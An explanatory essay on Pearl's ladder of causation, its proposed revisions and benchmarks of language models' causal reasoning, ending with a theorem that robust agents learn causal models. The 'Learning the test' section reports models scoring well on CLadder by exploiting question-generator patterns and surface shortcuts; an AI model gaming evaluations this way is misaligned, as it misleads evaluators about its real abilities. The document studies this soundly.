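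The proposal to make causal discovery Rung 0 probably reflects the order of work, since an analyst needs the diagram before using the adjustment formula. Pearl's ladder instead ranks questions by whether the answers to one determine the answers to another, and discovery does not come first in that ranking.

### A map instead of a ladder

The most thorough redesign is in *Navigating causal deep learning*, by Berrevoets, Kacprzyk and colleagues at Cambridge (2022). They object that Pearl's ladder doesn't distinguish a linear regression from a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Both are on rung 1 because the ladder classifies models only by causal knowledge. They propose a map with two axes, one for knowledge of causal structure and one for assumptions about the form of the equations.

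The structural axis has three levels, which they illustrate with smoking, cancer and death. On level 1 we know nothing about how the three relate. On level 2 we know some independences. Pretend that smoking kills only by causing cancer (it doesn't, as they point out). Then, among people with the same cancer status, knowing who smokes tells us nothing more about who dies. Three diagrams fit this pattern:

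- smoking → cancer → death
- smoking ← cancer ← death
- smoking ← cancer → death

On level 3, we know the first one is right. Level 2 includes some knowledge but no causal knowledge, so Berrevoets and colleagues call it a hypothetical "rung 1.5".

The axis passes both tests as a ranking of structural knowledge, because a causal diagram determines which independences it implies but those independences don't determine the diagram. The name "rung 1.5" is misleading, though. Whether two variables are independent is a fact about their joint distribution, so complete rung 1 knowledge already includes every fact on level 2.

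Level 2 does come close to rung 2 in one situation. Suppose that illness severity is unrelated to which doctor patients see, but that severe illness and a doctor who is more willing to treat both make treatment more likely. Among treated patients, those whose doctor is less willing to treat will then tend to be more severely ill. If we assume there are no hidden common causes and no effects that happen to cancel out, only the diagram with arrows from both illness and doctor into treatment fits this pattern. The independences then give us causal knowledge, but only because we made those assumptions.

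The other axis of the map ranks assumptions about the equations:

1. no assumptions about their form
2. an assumption about how unobserved factors enter, for instance that they are simply added on
3. an assumption about the shape of the rest, for instance that it is linear
4. fully known equations

*Causal Deep Learning* by Berrevoets, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2023) adds a third axis, for time, to an earlier framework and explains why the structural axis has no level for counterfactuals. Rungs 2 and 3 have the same structure, but rung 3 also requires knowledge of the functions that relate causes to effects. This agrees with Pearl's account of what counterfactuals require.

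Because the map has several axes, it no longer ranks models in a single order. A linear model with no diagram makes stronger assumptions on one axis, and a neural network with a full diagram makes stronger assumptions on the other, so neither set of assumptions contains the other.

### Layers between doing and imagining

Elias Bareinboim's group at Columbia University divided the space between rungs 2 and 3. The division is based on a kind of experiment that Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl described in 2015.

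In an ordinary trial, the coin flip replaces the doctor's decision, so nobody learns what the doctor would have done. But researchers could ask the doctor to write down a decision first, and then let the coin decide anyway. In the hospital, the patients whom doctors would have treated recover with probability 0.50 if they get the drug and 0.30 if they don't. The second figure is a rung 3 quantity, P(y_x | x′), because it combines what the doctors decided with an outcome under the opposite decision, but this trial measures it directly. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, call this procedure counterfactual randomisation.

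When doctors choose only between treating and not treating, the more elaborate trial is unnecessary. An ordinary trial shows that 0.45 of all patients would recover if nobody were treated. The records show that the half whom doctors leave untreated recover at a rate of 0.60, so the other half would recover at a rate of 0.30 if untreated. If doctors choose between drug A, drug B and nothing, the same subtraction gives only the average result of drug A across the two groups who would not have got it, not the result for each group.

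Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that a patient can go through a given causal process only once, because even if she is given an antidote and starts again, her body may have changed. From this they derive a test for whether any experiment could, in principle, sample a given counterfactual. The test is to trace every outcome in the counterfactual back through its causes. If the same variable would have to occur under two different conditions, no experiment can sample the counterfactual. Otherwise an experiment can, as long as the experimenter is able to intervene separately on each arrow in the diagram.

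Nobody can therefore observe the same patient's recovery both with and without the drug. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference and usually take it as a starting point, but here it follows from the more general assumption.

Some counterfactuals that sound just as impossible pass the test. In one of Raghavan and Bareinboim's examples, a college screens applicants for admission with one program and for scholarships with another. It wants to know whether an applicant who passes the first and fails the second would still have failed the second if she had been of a different race. The programs can infer race only from the name on the CV, so the college can send her CV to the admissions program under one name and to the scholarship program under another, which gives her two different perceived races at once.

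They simulated 1,000 classifiers for this college. When training penalised only rung 2 measures of unfairness, nearly half of the classifiers had a disparity above 5% on the measure the college cared about. When training used that counterfactual measure, almost all of them met the standard. The example depends on race showing only in the name, which is plausible for a standardised form but much less so for a personal essay.

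Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, turned these experiments into two new layers.

| Layer | What the experimenter does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches | Recovery among treated patients |
| 2 | Assigns a value | Recovery if everyone is treated |
| 2.25 | Records the natural value, then assigns one value for everything downstream | Recovery without the drug among patients whom doctors would have treated |
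| 2.5 | Records the natural value, then sends different values to different effects | Passing admissions under one name and failing the scholarship screen under another |
| 3 | Has no known experiment for what remains | Recovering with the drug and not without it |

They prove that each layer includes all the probabilities of the layer below. To show that the containment is strict, it's enough to find two models that agree on one layer and disagree on the next. The three-way choice between drugs does this for layers 2 and 2.25. For layers 2.25 and 2.5, suppose that the college's two programs always reach the same verdict when they see the same name. In one model the name doesn't affect the verdict, and in another each name gets its own coin flip. No experiment that shows both programs the same name can distinguish these models. With different names, the programs always agree in the first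 model and agree half the time in the second. The no-harm model and the independent-scores model of the hospital agree on everything up to layer 2.5 but disagree about the patient who took the drug and recovered.

So the new layers have the properties that make Pearl's rungs a hierarchy, at least in general. But for one yes-or-no treatment and its outcome, layer 2.25 adds nothing to layer 2, as the subtraction shows. Yang and Bareinboim say that not every researcher will need the extra layers.

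### What stronger assumptions buy

The layers are most useful for seeing which assumptions an analysis depends on. The assumptions in a causal diagram are in the arrows it leaves out, and the same missing arrow is a stronger assumption on a higher layer.

Another example from Raghavan and Bareinboim is an AI system that issues speeding tickets from camera footage. Auditors suspect that it penalises red cars. Colour might affect tickets directly, or through speed if other drivers react differently to a red car. If we assume for simplicity that the diagram has no hidden common causes, it implies on rung 2 that cars assigned to be red go as fast as cars that happen to be red, which an experiment can check. On rung 3, it also implies that a car's pair of speeds, one if red and one if blue, is unrelated to its actual colour. Nobody sees both speeds on the same drive, so no known experiment could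 prove this wrong.

The auditors want to know how often the system would ticket a car that looks red but is driven as if it were blue. Rung 2 assumptions are too weak to express this question. The auditors can express it with layer 2.5 assumptions, which they can test by recolouring the cars in the footage. Full rung 3 assumptions would also give an answer, but they include the untestable claim about pairs of speeds, which the auditors don't need. Yang and Bareinboim recommend using the weakest assumptions that can express the question.

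For some questions, every sufficient set includes something untestable. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) describes a method for choosing experiments by cost. In one worked example, four of the five candidates are feasible experiments, and the fifth is the assumption that physical activity never gives diabetes to someone who would otherwise not have it. No trial can measure this, so the cost assigned to it is the cost of committing to the assumption. In the hospital example, the corresponding commitment is the no-harm assumption, which narrows the range of answers to a single number.

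In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) study which further counterfactuals can be computed from data collected through counterfactual randomisation, and how much those data narrow the range of possible values for the rest.

### Sorting by potential outcomes

Most statisticians and economists use potential outcomes instead of Pearl's notation, writing Y(1) for a patient's outcome with treatment and Y(0) for her outcome without it. Wu and Wang use this language to decide which rung a quantity belongs to. A quantity is on rung 2 if it depends only on the separate distributions of Y(1) and Y(0), and on rung 3 if it depends on their joint distribution. They also put questions about a single individual's outcomes on rung 3, in a separate sublayer.

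In the hospital example, the separate distributions are the two recovery rates, the sizes of the four patient groups give the joint distribution, and the individual question is which group a particular patient is in. Knowing every patient's group would determine the group sizes, but the sizes wouldn't reveal which group each patient is in, so containment and strictness hold for this step too. Wu and Wang describe this ordering as familiar and don't claim a new hierarchy.

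Formally, Pearl's rung 3 consists of probabilities for a population. Someone who knew all of them would still know only that the recovered patient has a 0.40 chance of owing her recovery to the drug, not whether she does. By the two conditions, the individual level is a real step above rung 3, and it has a better claim to be a fourth rung than "why" does. It is also very hard to reach. For an outcome such as blood pressure, one could assume that each patient would be at the same percentile with or without the drug. Anyone who accepts that assumption can work out the blood pressure each treated patient would have had without the drug, and each untreated patient with it.

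The exact boundaries between rungs are partly a matter of convention. For example, the recovery rate without the drug among patients whom doctors would have treated is on rung 3 in Pearl's notation, but Yang and Bareinboim put it on layer 2.25. Wu and Wang put the effect computed from this rate on rung 2, because the effect compares two separate distributions within one group of patients. They note that people can disagree about the rung and still agree about which data would answer the question.

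### Is rung 3 empirical?

The statistician Philip Dawid prefers to do without rung 3. Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, argued that nobody can observe a counterfactual or check modelling assumptions about it against data, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. The hospital's 0.40 and 0.62 are an example. His alternative uses graphs, interventions and decision theory but, as Shpitser (2022) notes, avoids counterfactual quantities. This in effect leaves a ladder with two rungs. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, calls Dawid's framework compatible in many respects with causal diagrams.

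Pearl (2000) replied to the original attack by arguing that the pair of outcomes Dawid called metaphysical comes from real features of the patient. If her frailty is real and determines both whether she recovers with the drug and whether she recovers without it, both outcomes are as real as her frailty. This is a good answer to the charge that counterfactuals are meaningless, but it doesn't help much with the charge that they are untestable, because the two hospital models assume different kinds of frailty and no trial can distinguish the models.

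For a long time, Pearl's side accepted much of that second charge. Shpitser and Pearl (2012) wrote in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* that no experiment can show how people who received a treatment would have fared without it, because nobody can both take it and not take it. Counterfactual randomisation shows this for a group, because the doctor's written decision identifies the people who would have been treated, and the coin leaves some of them untreated. Raghavan and Bareinboim quote Dawid's claim alongside Shpitser and Pearl's as examples of the common belief that their own work refutes.

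They refute Dawid's objection for part of rung 3, but it still holds for everything above layer 2.5, including the question about the patient who took the drug and recovered. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes separating a model into the part that experiments can usually test and the counterfactual part that they can't, and treating the second as an open choice by the analyst rather than something to estimate. The hospital's analyst would report 0.65 and 0.45 as findings, then say which assumption about frailty she had chosen.

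Researchers still disagree about whether doctors should use rung 3 quantities to choose treatments, as Pearl and others have proposed. Dawid (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, calls this approach "dangerously misguided" and defends the traditional one based on statistical decision theory, in which a doctor compares recovery rates with and without the drug among similar patients. Both hospital models give the same rates, so the doctor would prescribe the drug in either case.

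The drug harms nobody in the no-harm model, but in the independent-scores model it harms 95 patients and helps 295. The net gain is 200 patients in both models, so the difference doesn't matter to a doctor who counts every recovery equally. It would change the decision only for someone who thinks harming a patient is more than three times as bad as failing to help one. That view is defensible in medicine, but a doctor who holds it can't learn from any trial which model is true.

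Courts can't avoid rung 3 in this way, because their test for what caused an injury is counterfactual. Imbens observes that such questions come up routinely in law and much less in economics, and that data usually narrow the answer to a range. For the recovered patient, that range extends above and below the "more likely than not" threshold, so the verdict would depend on which side's assumption the court accepted.

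## Testing language models rung by rung

Pearl placed machine learning on rung 1, most famously in his remark that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting". Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers, and curve fitting means finding a function that passes close to a set of data points. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, quotes the remark as Pearl's explanation of why AI systems go wrong. Researchers usually place reinforcement learning on rung 2.

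A machine's place on the ladder could depend on the data it learns from, the method by which it learns, or the questions it can answer afterwards. "Curve fitting" describes a method, which does very little to determine the rung, since the same program learns rung 1 answers from a hospital's ordinary records and rung 2 answers from a randomised trial.

### Pearl changes his mind about text

Pearl long took the hierarchy theorem, which concerns data, to limit what learning machines could do. After ChatGPT appeared, Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked him whether AI programs were still on the first rung. Pearl said that this had changed and that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", which may contain information from rungs 2 and 3. He had not considered this when he argued that observational data could not answer causal questions.

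The theorem still holds, because a model that only reads medical journals is on rung 1 with respect to the journals, even though it can learn rung 2 facts about drugs from them. It therefore makes little sense to ask which rung a machine is on without naming the subject. In 2026 Fokoué still confined nearly all language models to rung 1, a stricter position than Pearl's.

Pearl also tried ChatGPT on the firing squad example. When he asked whether the prisoner would have lived if one soldier had held his fire, it first digressed into topics such as the danger of shooting people. After more prompting, it answered that the other soldier would still have fired, an answer Pearl graded A+. He still denied that it had a causal model, and predicted that it would need prompting from scratch on a problem with the same structure but a different subject, such as inoculations.

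### Learning by doing

In reinforcement learning, the rung depends on whose actions the program learns from. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) puts watching another agent act on rung 1 and learning the effects of one's own actions on rung 2. Schulte and Poupart (2024) explain this difference in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*.

A program that learns online chooses its own actions and observes the results. It has access to everything that influences its choices, so no hidden factor can influence both the choice and the result. The conditional probability of a reward, given the action and the situation, therefore equals the probability under the do-operator. A program that learns offline works from records of someone else's actions, and that person may have known things the records omit.

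In hockey, for example, a player's health affects both whether she shoots and whether she scores. She knows when she is injured, so she can learn from experience how shooting affects her chance of scoring. Her coach sees only shots and goals. If healthy players both shoot and score more often, the coach will overestimate how much everyone would score by shooting more. Offline learning, which uses records of others' actions, avoids this bias when nothing is hidden, as in the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned from the games of Go masters, who could see nothing on the board that the program could not.

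Schulte and Poupart also split rung 3 into what-if and hindsight questions. A what-if question is about what would have happened had a player shot instead of passing. A hindsight question also takes the outcome into account, such as what would have happened had she shot, given that she passed and her team failed to score. An online learner can answer the what-if question from conditional probabilities, because its own choice reveals nothing hidden about the situation. The hindsight question requires a causal model, because the outcome is evidence about hidden factors. For example, a failed attack is evidence that the opposing goalkeeper was having a good day. In general, what-if questions belong on the layer between doing and imagining that Yang and Bareinboim numbered 2.25. For an online learner, that layer gives the same numbers as rungs 1 and 2.

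Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning is at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but he said it cannot infer anything from this about a third move it has not tried, or predict the result of combining two actions it has tried only separately. This is a fair point, because Rung 2 includes the result of every possible intervention, and trial and error covers only some of them.

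The method of learning doesn't lift a program to rung 2 either. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) describes how game-playing programs learn. The final result of a game gives hardly any guidance about individual moves, so the program learns to predict how promising each position is, and corrects each prediction against its own later ones. This is curve fitting, but the program's answers are causal because it made the moves itself.

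### CLadder

Testing Pearl's prediction about inoculations requires many problems that share a causal structure but differ in subject. In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a benchmark (a standard set of questions for comparing models) with about 10,000 such problems. Jin (2024) explains in *Causality for Natural Language Processing* that the idea came from the "causal inference engine" in *The Book of Why*. Vamosi (2025) counts 3,160 questions on each of rungs 1 and 2 and 3,792 on rung 3 in *CRAwDAD*.

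To write a question, a program picks a causal diagram, some probabilities and a type of query, and turns them into a short story ending in a yes-or-no question. It computes the correct answer from the same inputs. The story states the diagram and the numbers, so a model needs no knowledge of the subject. Some versions also make such knowledge useless. In one, a variable is out of place, so that ear shape affects tar deposits in the lungs. In another, every variable is an invented word, as in "zory affects gwet", so a model can't have memorised any facts about it.

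One of the questions is about students at elite institutions. Talent and hard work both affect admission, and the correlation between the two among admitted students is −0.66. Does talent affect whether these students are hard-working?

The answer is no, even though −0.66 is a strong correlation. The diagram is talent → admission ← effort, and no path of arrows leads from talent to effort, so making a student more talented would not change her effort. The correlation comes from looking only at students who got in. Suppose that of 400 applicants, 100 are talented and hard-working, 100 are only talented, 100 are only hard-working and 100 are neither, and the institution rejects only the last group. Half of the 200 talented students it admits are hard-working, while all 100 of the other admitted students are. Talent and effort were unrelated among the applicants, but their correlation among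 admitted students is −0.5. Statisticians call admission a collider because two arrows meet there, and the misleading correlation that results from this kind of selection is called collider bias.

In 2023, GPT-4 answered 70.4% of CLadder questions correctly when a prompt called CausalCoT led it through the formal steps, compared with about 50% for guessing. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 83.4% on rung 1 and 67.5% on rung 2 with this prompt, and Vamosi reports 62.05% on rung 3.

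GPT-4 scored lower on the higher rungs of CLadder, probably because the formulas there are longer. The ladder doesn't predict this drop, so the drop doesn't confirm it. The ladder ranks questions by the information needed to answer them, and CLadder supplies that information every time.

Chen and colleagues, who added Rung 0 to the ladder, built a much larger benchmark called CaLM in 2024. They tested 28 models on its 126,334 items, which cover 46 tasks in English and Chinese. One of the rung 3 tasks is the probability of necessity, calculated earlier for the hospital patient who took the drug and recovered. They sorted the models' mistakes into 12 types, including giving the same response to every question. The models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the scores are now out of date.

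Jin describes another test, Corr2Cause, in which a model must work out which causal relationships follow from a list of correlations. Seventeen models did little better than chance. Extra training on examples of the task helped them with similar questions, but they still failed on questions of a different kind.

### Changing the problem

Invented words are one way to separate reasoning from recall. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) alters whole problems instead, using three levels modeled on Pearl's ladder.

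A school maths problem of the kind these tests use might say that a farmer collects 20 eggs, eats 3, bakes 5 into muffins and sells the rest at $2 each, then ask how much she earns. The answer is $24. The first level, observe, is the published problem, which may have been in a model's training data. The second, mutate, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant detail. The third, imagine, keeps the original text and adds a sentence that revises the problem, such as "Suppose she had baked 7 eggs into muffins", which changes the answer to $20.

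Xu and colleagues automate this by turning a problem into a short Python program, changing the program, and having a language model describe the change in English. Running the changed program gives the correct answer, so nobody has to write an answer key. They checked samples by hand and found that at most about 7% of the altered questions of any type were faulty.

Most models got around 95% of the original maths problems right. Changing only the numbers lowered nearly every model's score by about 10 points, though the reasoning was the same. Scores fell further on the third level. Models did worse on third-level problems with three steps than on published problems with seven, so length doesn't explain the drop. On CLadder questions, adding a counterfactual revision lowered accuracy by about 20%. The most recent model in these results is OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Accuracy rose considerably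 when the prompt included worked examples of altered problems alongside ordinary ones, which suggests that some of the difficulty came from the unfamiliar format.

The three levels do not form a strict hierarchy like Pearl's, because the upper levels require more work and care but no new kind of information. Anyone who has the Python program for the original problem can answer every altered version by editing a line. The levels are still useful for ranking tests by how well they resist memorisation.

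### Scores in 2026

By 2025, models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering had overtaken GPT-4 on CLadder. Vamosi ran two mid-sized open models on all 10,112 questions. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 78.0% and Qwen3 got 84.2%. Vamosi then had one model answer and the other criticise the answer, for up to four rounds. This debate raised the scores to 87.5% and 89.4%, with the largest gains on counterfactuals. On the question about elite students, DeepSeek-R1 first took the correlation of −0.66 as proof of an effect and changed its answer after Qwen3 explained the collider.

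The most recent results come from Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), who used CLadder's own program to produce 9,866 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% correctly when it could reason first and 81.4% when it could not, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered 93.5% and 84.4% correctly. The table compares the two models, with reasoning, to a random forest, a simple statistical classifier that Clarke and colleagues trained on surface features of the questions, such as the first two probabilities in the text and whether words such as "increase" appear.

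| What the question asks about | Rung | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely an outcome is overall | 1 | 93.8% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Correlation | 1 | 90.4% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Collider bias | 1 | 100.0% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Average effect of a treatment | 2 | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Effect on those who got the treatment | 2 | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| One cause making another less likely | 2 | 92.2% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
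| What to adjust for (74 questions) | 2 | 62.2% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Direct effect | 3 | 81.2% | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| Indirect effect | 3 | 81.5% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Counterfactuals without chance | 3 | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| **All questions** | | **86.8%** | **94.7%** | **93.5%** |

Scores no longer fall steeply from one rung to the next. GPT-5.5 averages about 96% on rung 1, 95% on rung 2 and 92% on rung 3. A model's score on any rung also depends partly on how the benchmark assigns tasks to rungs. CaLM, for example, puts explaining away (where evidence for one cause makes another less likely) on rung 1, collider bias on rung 2, and the effect of treatment on the treated on rung 3.

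Weaker models, and models that must answer without reasoning first, still mix up the rungs. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* measures "rung collapse", in which a model answers a question about intervention as if it were about association. On CLadder's rung 2 questions, the rate ranged from 31.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 47.6% for the small GPT-5.4-nano.

### Learning the test

Clarke and colleagues do not think the 94.7% score is evidence of causal reasoning. They suspect that models were trained on CLadder questions and learned the patterns of the program that generates them. Newly generated questions don't prevent this, because they follow the same patterns.

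Some of these patterns in CLadder are easy to exploit. In most questions about the average effect of a treatment, comparing the first two probabilities in the text is enough to get the answer, even though the text can contain as many as seven. This rule would fail on the hospital example, where the raw recovery rates suggest the wrong answer, but CLadder seldom includes such cases. Questions about collider bias are even easier to exploit, because the answer to "Does X affect Y?" is always no and the answer to "Does X not affect Y?" is always yes, whatever the diagram or the correlation.

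Small open models learn such habits quickly. Four of them scored between 52% and 64% on the new questions before training on CLadder. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 training examples and above 94% after 16,000.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Without the background and the causal diagram, five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Removing some or all of the probabilities made the questions impossible to solve by calculation, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Deleting a single word could also matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 always got one question right until they removed "hard" from "hard-working", and then it almost always got it wrong.

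This evidence is a strong reason not to take the overall score at face value, but weaker evidence that the models rely only on shortcuts. A model can often guess a missing diagram, since the stories are about familiar subjects and it can infer from the remaining numbers which variables matter. Invented words don't hurt performance. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on the version of CLadder that uses them, so it isn't relying on facts about smoking or admissions.

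The table contains two further reasons for doubt. If GPT-5.6 Sol had absorbed the habits of the question-writing program, it should have learned the simple rule for collider bias early, yet it got only 69.7% of those questions right. And on counterfactuals without chance, such as the firing squad problem, the surface features didn't help the random forest, which scored 48.6%, while both models scored over 93%. A large model could learn subtler patterns than a random forest can, but Pearl expected ChatGPT to fail these counterfactual questions whenever the subject changed, and his prediction no longer looks right.

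Clarke and colleagues also tested GPT models on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is chance level, while the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. It is strange that the test found no difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the way the questions are presented or scored may be the cause. Until someone finds the cause, though, the result is a reason not to treat a high CLadder score as evidence of general ability.

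### When the question does not supply the diagram

CLadder leaves much of a causal analyst's work untested. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder supplies the causal diagram and the numbers, so it doesn't test whether a model can judge if the evidence justifies a causal claim. A doctor who reads that treated patients recover less often has no such diagram, and the right response may be to say that the figures don't settle whether the treatment caused the difference.

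Newer tests require this judgement. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes one in which a model reads a short story in everyday language and judges whether it supports a causal claim. The stories cover all three rungs, and rung 1 has its own traps, such as regression to the mean. Patients who enrol in a study when they feel worst will tend to improve afterwards even if the treatment does nothing. Such a test has to count both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims, because a model that rejects every claim would never fall into a trap.

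Other tests evaluate AI agents, including *CausalDS* (2026), which gives them causal problems in data science. In one of its rankings, GPT-6 came first with a 96.1% pass rate, against 81.0% for GPT-5.5. In another, GPT-6 passed 90.4% of the time but came fourth on the benchmark's overall score, behind the Chinese model GLM 5.3, among others. *CausalGame* (2026) tests agents' causal reasoning in games. Scores there are lower, and larger models don't always do much better. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6, while GPT-5.5 averaged 58.4, almost the same as the much smaller GPT-5 mini.

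The best current models correctly answer more than 90% of questions on every rung when the question states the causal structure. The best agents do about as well on causal problems in data science, but performance in games is less consistent. These systems can no longer be accurately described as confined to association.

### Causal parrots

The sceptical view takes its name from *Causal Parrots*, a 2023 paper by Matej Zečević and colleagues, which argues that language models may "talk causality" but are not causal. On this view, a model that correctly says smoking causes cancer is repeating a sentence that people have written many times. *RAudit* (2026) describes the debate as unresolved.

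The view is partly right, because recalling a causal fact is different from working one out, and a benchmark of well-known facts can't separate the two. Xu and colleagues measured drops in performance after changing a few numbers, as one would expect if the models of that time relied partly on recall.

One reply is that learning causal facts from others and repeating them is a legitimate way to know them. Pearl compared learning from text to learning from teachers who got their knowledge from books and never did an experiment. This is how most people know that smoking causes cancer. A contributor to *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that text also records how people made decisions, so ChatGPT can pick up causal reasoning by imitation, without having acted on anything during its training. Pearl still sees a difference, because he thinks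 humans are born with a template for causal models and update it throughout their lives.

Another reply to the parrot argument is that recalling a method is different from recalling a fact. A student who memorised the adjustment formula from a textbook and applies it to made-up variables such as zory and gwet is doing what most teachers would call reasoning. A model that does the same deserves the same description. A model that has instead memorised that the first two probabilities in a CLadder question give away the answer does not, because that rule, unlike the formula, doesn't work outside CLadder. Tests of analogy, which keep the relations and change everything else, are also relevant.

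*RAudit* tests for understanding by checking whether models endorse fallacies such as Simpson's paradox under social pressure, on the assumption that a model that grasps the structure should not give in. This seems a doubtful test, since plenty of people who understand Simpson's paradox have given in to pressure from a boss.

### Association without limits, or causation without understanding

Critics have also objected to the ladder as a measure of machines, for opposite reasons. Some argue that association can do far more than Pearl allowed, which would make rung 1 a misleading label for systems that learn by it. Others hold that machines can't understand anything, even if they reach rung 3.

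The first criticism draws on Rothschild's paper, which is about human learning and doesn't discuss Pearl. Associationism is the old idea that minds learn by gradually strengthening and weakening links between things they experience together. Critics long held that such learning was too weak to explain human thought. Rothschild quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that there were principled reasons why neural networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from one example.

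Rothschild thinks this argument has nearly collapsed. Language models, image generators and game-playing programs all learn by making a guess, measuring the error and adjusting slightly to reduce it. A language model guesses a missing word, and the text supplies the answer. Nobody had to teach it grammar or logic separately.

Rothschild also distinguishes training a system from running it. Training is slow, gradual and associative, but what the trained system does with a new problem can look much more like reasoning. If that is right, "curve fitting" fairly describes how people build these systems but is a poor guide to what they can do.

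According to the same paper, learning by error correction works only inside carefully designed networks. Rothschild also notes that deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of systems that obey them. This is close to Pearl's original complaint that it is hard to infer a system's mechanism from observations of it. Language models get around this difficulty by training on what Newton and his successors wrote.

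Bishop makes the opposite criticism. Pearl wanted to fix the failures of AI by replacing reasoning by association with causal reasoning, and the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis similarly wanted machines with a built-in grasp of time, space and causality. Bishop thinks neither approach would work, because a computer only carries out computations, which cannot produce understanding. His argument follows John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese gives good answers to questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols, without understanding any of his answers.

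Bishop added in 2020 that there had been almost no progress in getting machines to apply knowledge from one field to another. That now looks wrong, because a single model can answer questions about admissions, tar deposits and zory. No test score would affect Bishop's argument about understanding, though. If Bishop is right, a computer could answer every question on all three rungs correctly and still understand none of them, like the man in the room.

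## The proof that agents which adapt to change must learn a causal model

A high test score doesn't show that a system has learned causal structure, because a shortcut may produce the same answers. But shortcuts tend to fail when conditions change, which makes a proof possible. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that keeps performing well across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its surroundings, regardless of how it was trained.

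*Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts such an agent with a thermostat, which reaches its target temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. If someone swapped the heater and air conditioner wires, the thermostat would heat a hot room. An agent that kept the room comfortable after any rewiring would need to know what each wire does.

Richens and Everitt point out that the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) is much weaker than the claim people often credit to it, that every good controller of a system must have a model of that system. The theorem proves only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and a controller that always did the same thing could satisfy that.

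### What the theorem assumes

Regret is the gap between the best possible policy's average score and the agent's average score in the same conditions. If the best policy averages 0.65 and the agent averages 0.60, the agent's regret is 0.05.

Imagine that the hospital uses a program to decide, for each patient, whether to book a bed for next week. The program earns a point for booking a bed for a patient who fails to recover, or for not booking one for a patient who recovers. Otherwise it earns nothing. It has no information about individual patients. The theorem then requires the following:

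- The decision doesn't affect anything else that the score depends on. Booking a bed neither cures nor harms anybody.
- No single decision is best in all conditions.
- The agent has low regret under every shift in a large set. These shifts include setting any variable to a fixed value, changing its values by a rule that ignores the other variables, and any random mixture of such changes.
- The agent knows which shift has happened, but gets no new training afterwards.

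The theorem also covers agents that adapt without knowing the shift, because knowing it makes the task easier. Anyone recovering the causal model from an agent's decisions must know which variables exist and how those decisions are scored.

A perfect agent's decisions then determine the causal diagram and all its probabilities, for every variable that affects the score. As with the hierarchy theorem, this holds for almost all environments. It fails, for example, when a variable changes how widely the scores vary but never their average, because the best decision never depends on that variable.

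### Recovering the hospital from one decision

The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. To control the score despite disturbances, an agent must know how the score's direct causes work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

Suppose an observer watches the booking program but never sees a patient. When everyone gets the drug, 65% of patients recover, so the program books no beds. Then an infection strikes patients at random and always prevents recovery. If a share q of patients escapes it, the recovery rate is 0.65q. The program should start booking beds when this rate falls below one half, that is, when q drops below 0.5/0.65, or about 0.77. The observer sees the program switch at 0.77 and calculates that the recovery rate without the infection is 0.5/0.77, or about 0.65.

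When nobody gets the drug, only 45% recover, and the program books beds from the start. The observer needs a shift in the other direction, which makes a random share of patients recover no matter what. If the shift leaves a share q of patients unaffected, the recovery rate is 1 − 0.55q, and the program stops booking beds when q falls to 0.91. Solving for the original rate gives 0.45. From the program's decisions about beds alone, the observer has found that the drug raises recovery by 20 points.

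The observer can find the four recovery rates in the same way, by fixing treatment and severity together. The rates are 0.4 with the drug and 0.2 without it for severe patients, and 0.9 and 0.7 for mild ones. The observer can then learn the rest of the causal model by letting one variable at a time behave naturally.

| Shift | Recovery rate found from the switch | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 0.65, a mix of 0.4 and 0.9 | Half of the patients are severely ill |
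| Nobody treated | 0.45, a mix of 0.2 and 0.7 | Still half, so the drug doesn't affect severity |
| All patients severe, doctors prescribe as usual | 0.36, a mix of 0.4 and 0.2 | Doctors treat 80% of severe patients |
| All patients mild, doctors prescribe as usual | 0.74, a mix of 0.9 and 0.7 | Doctors treat 20% of mild patients, so severity affects treatment |

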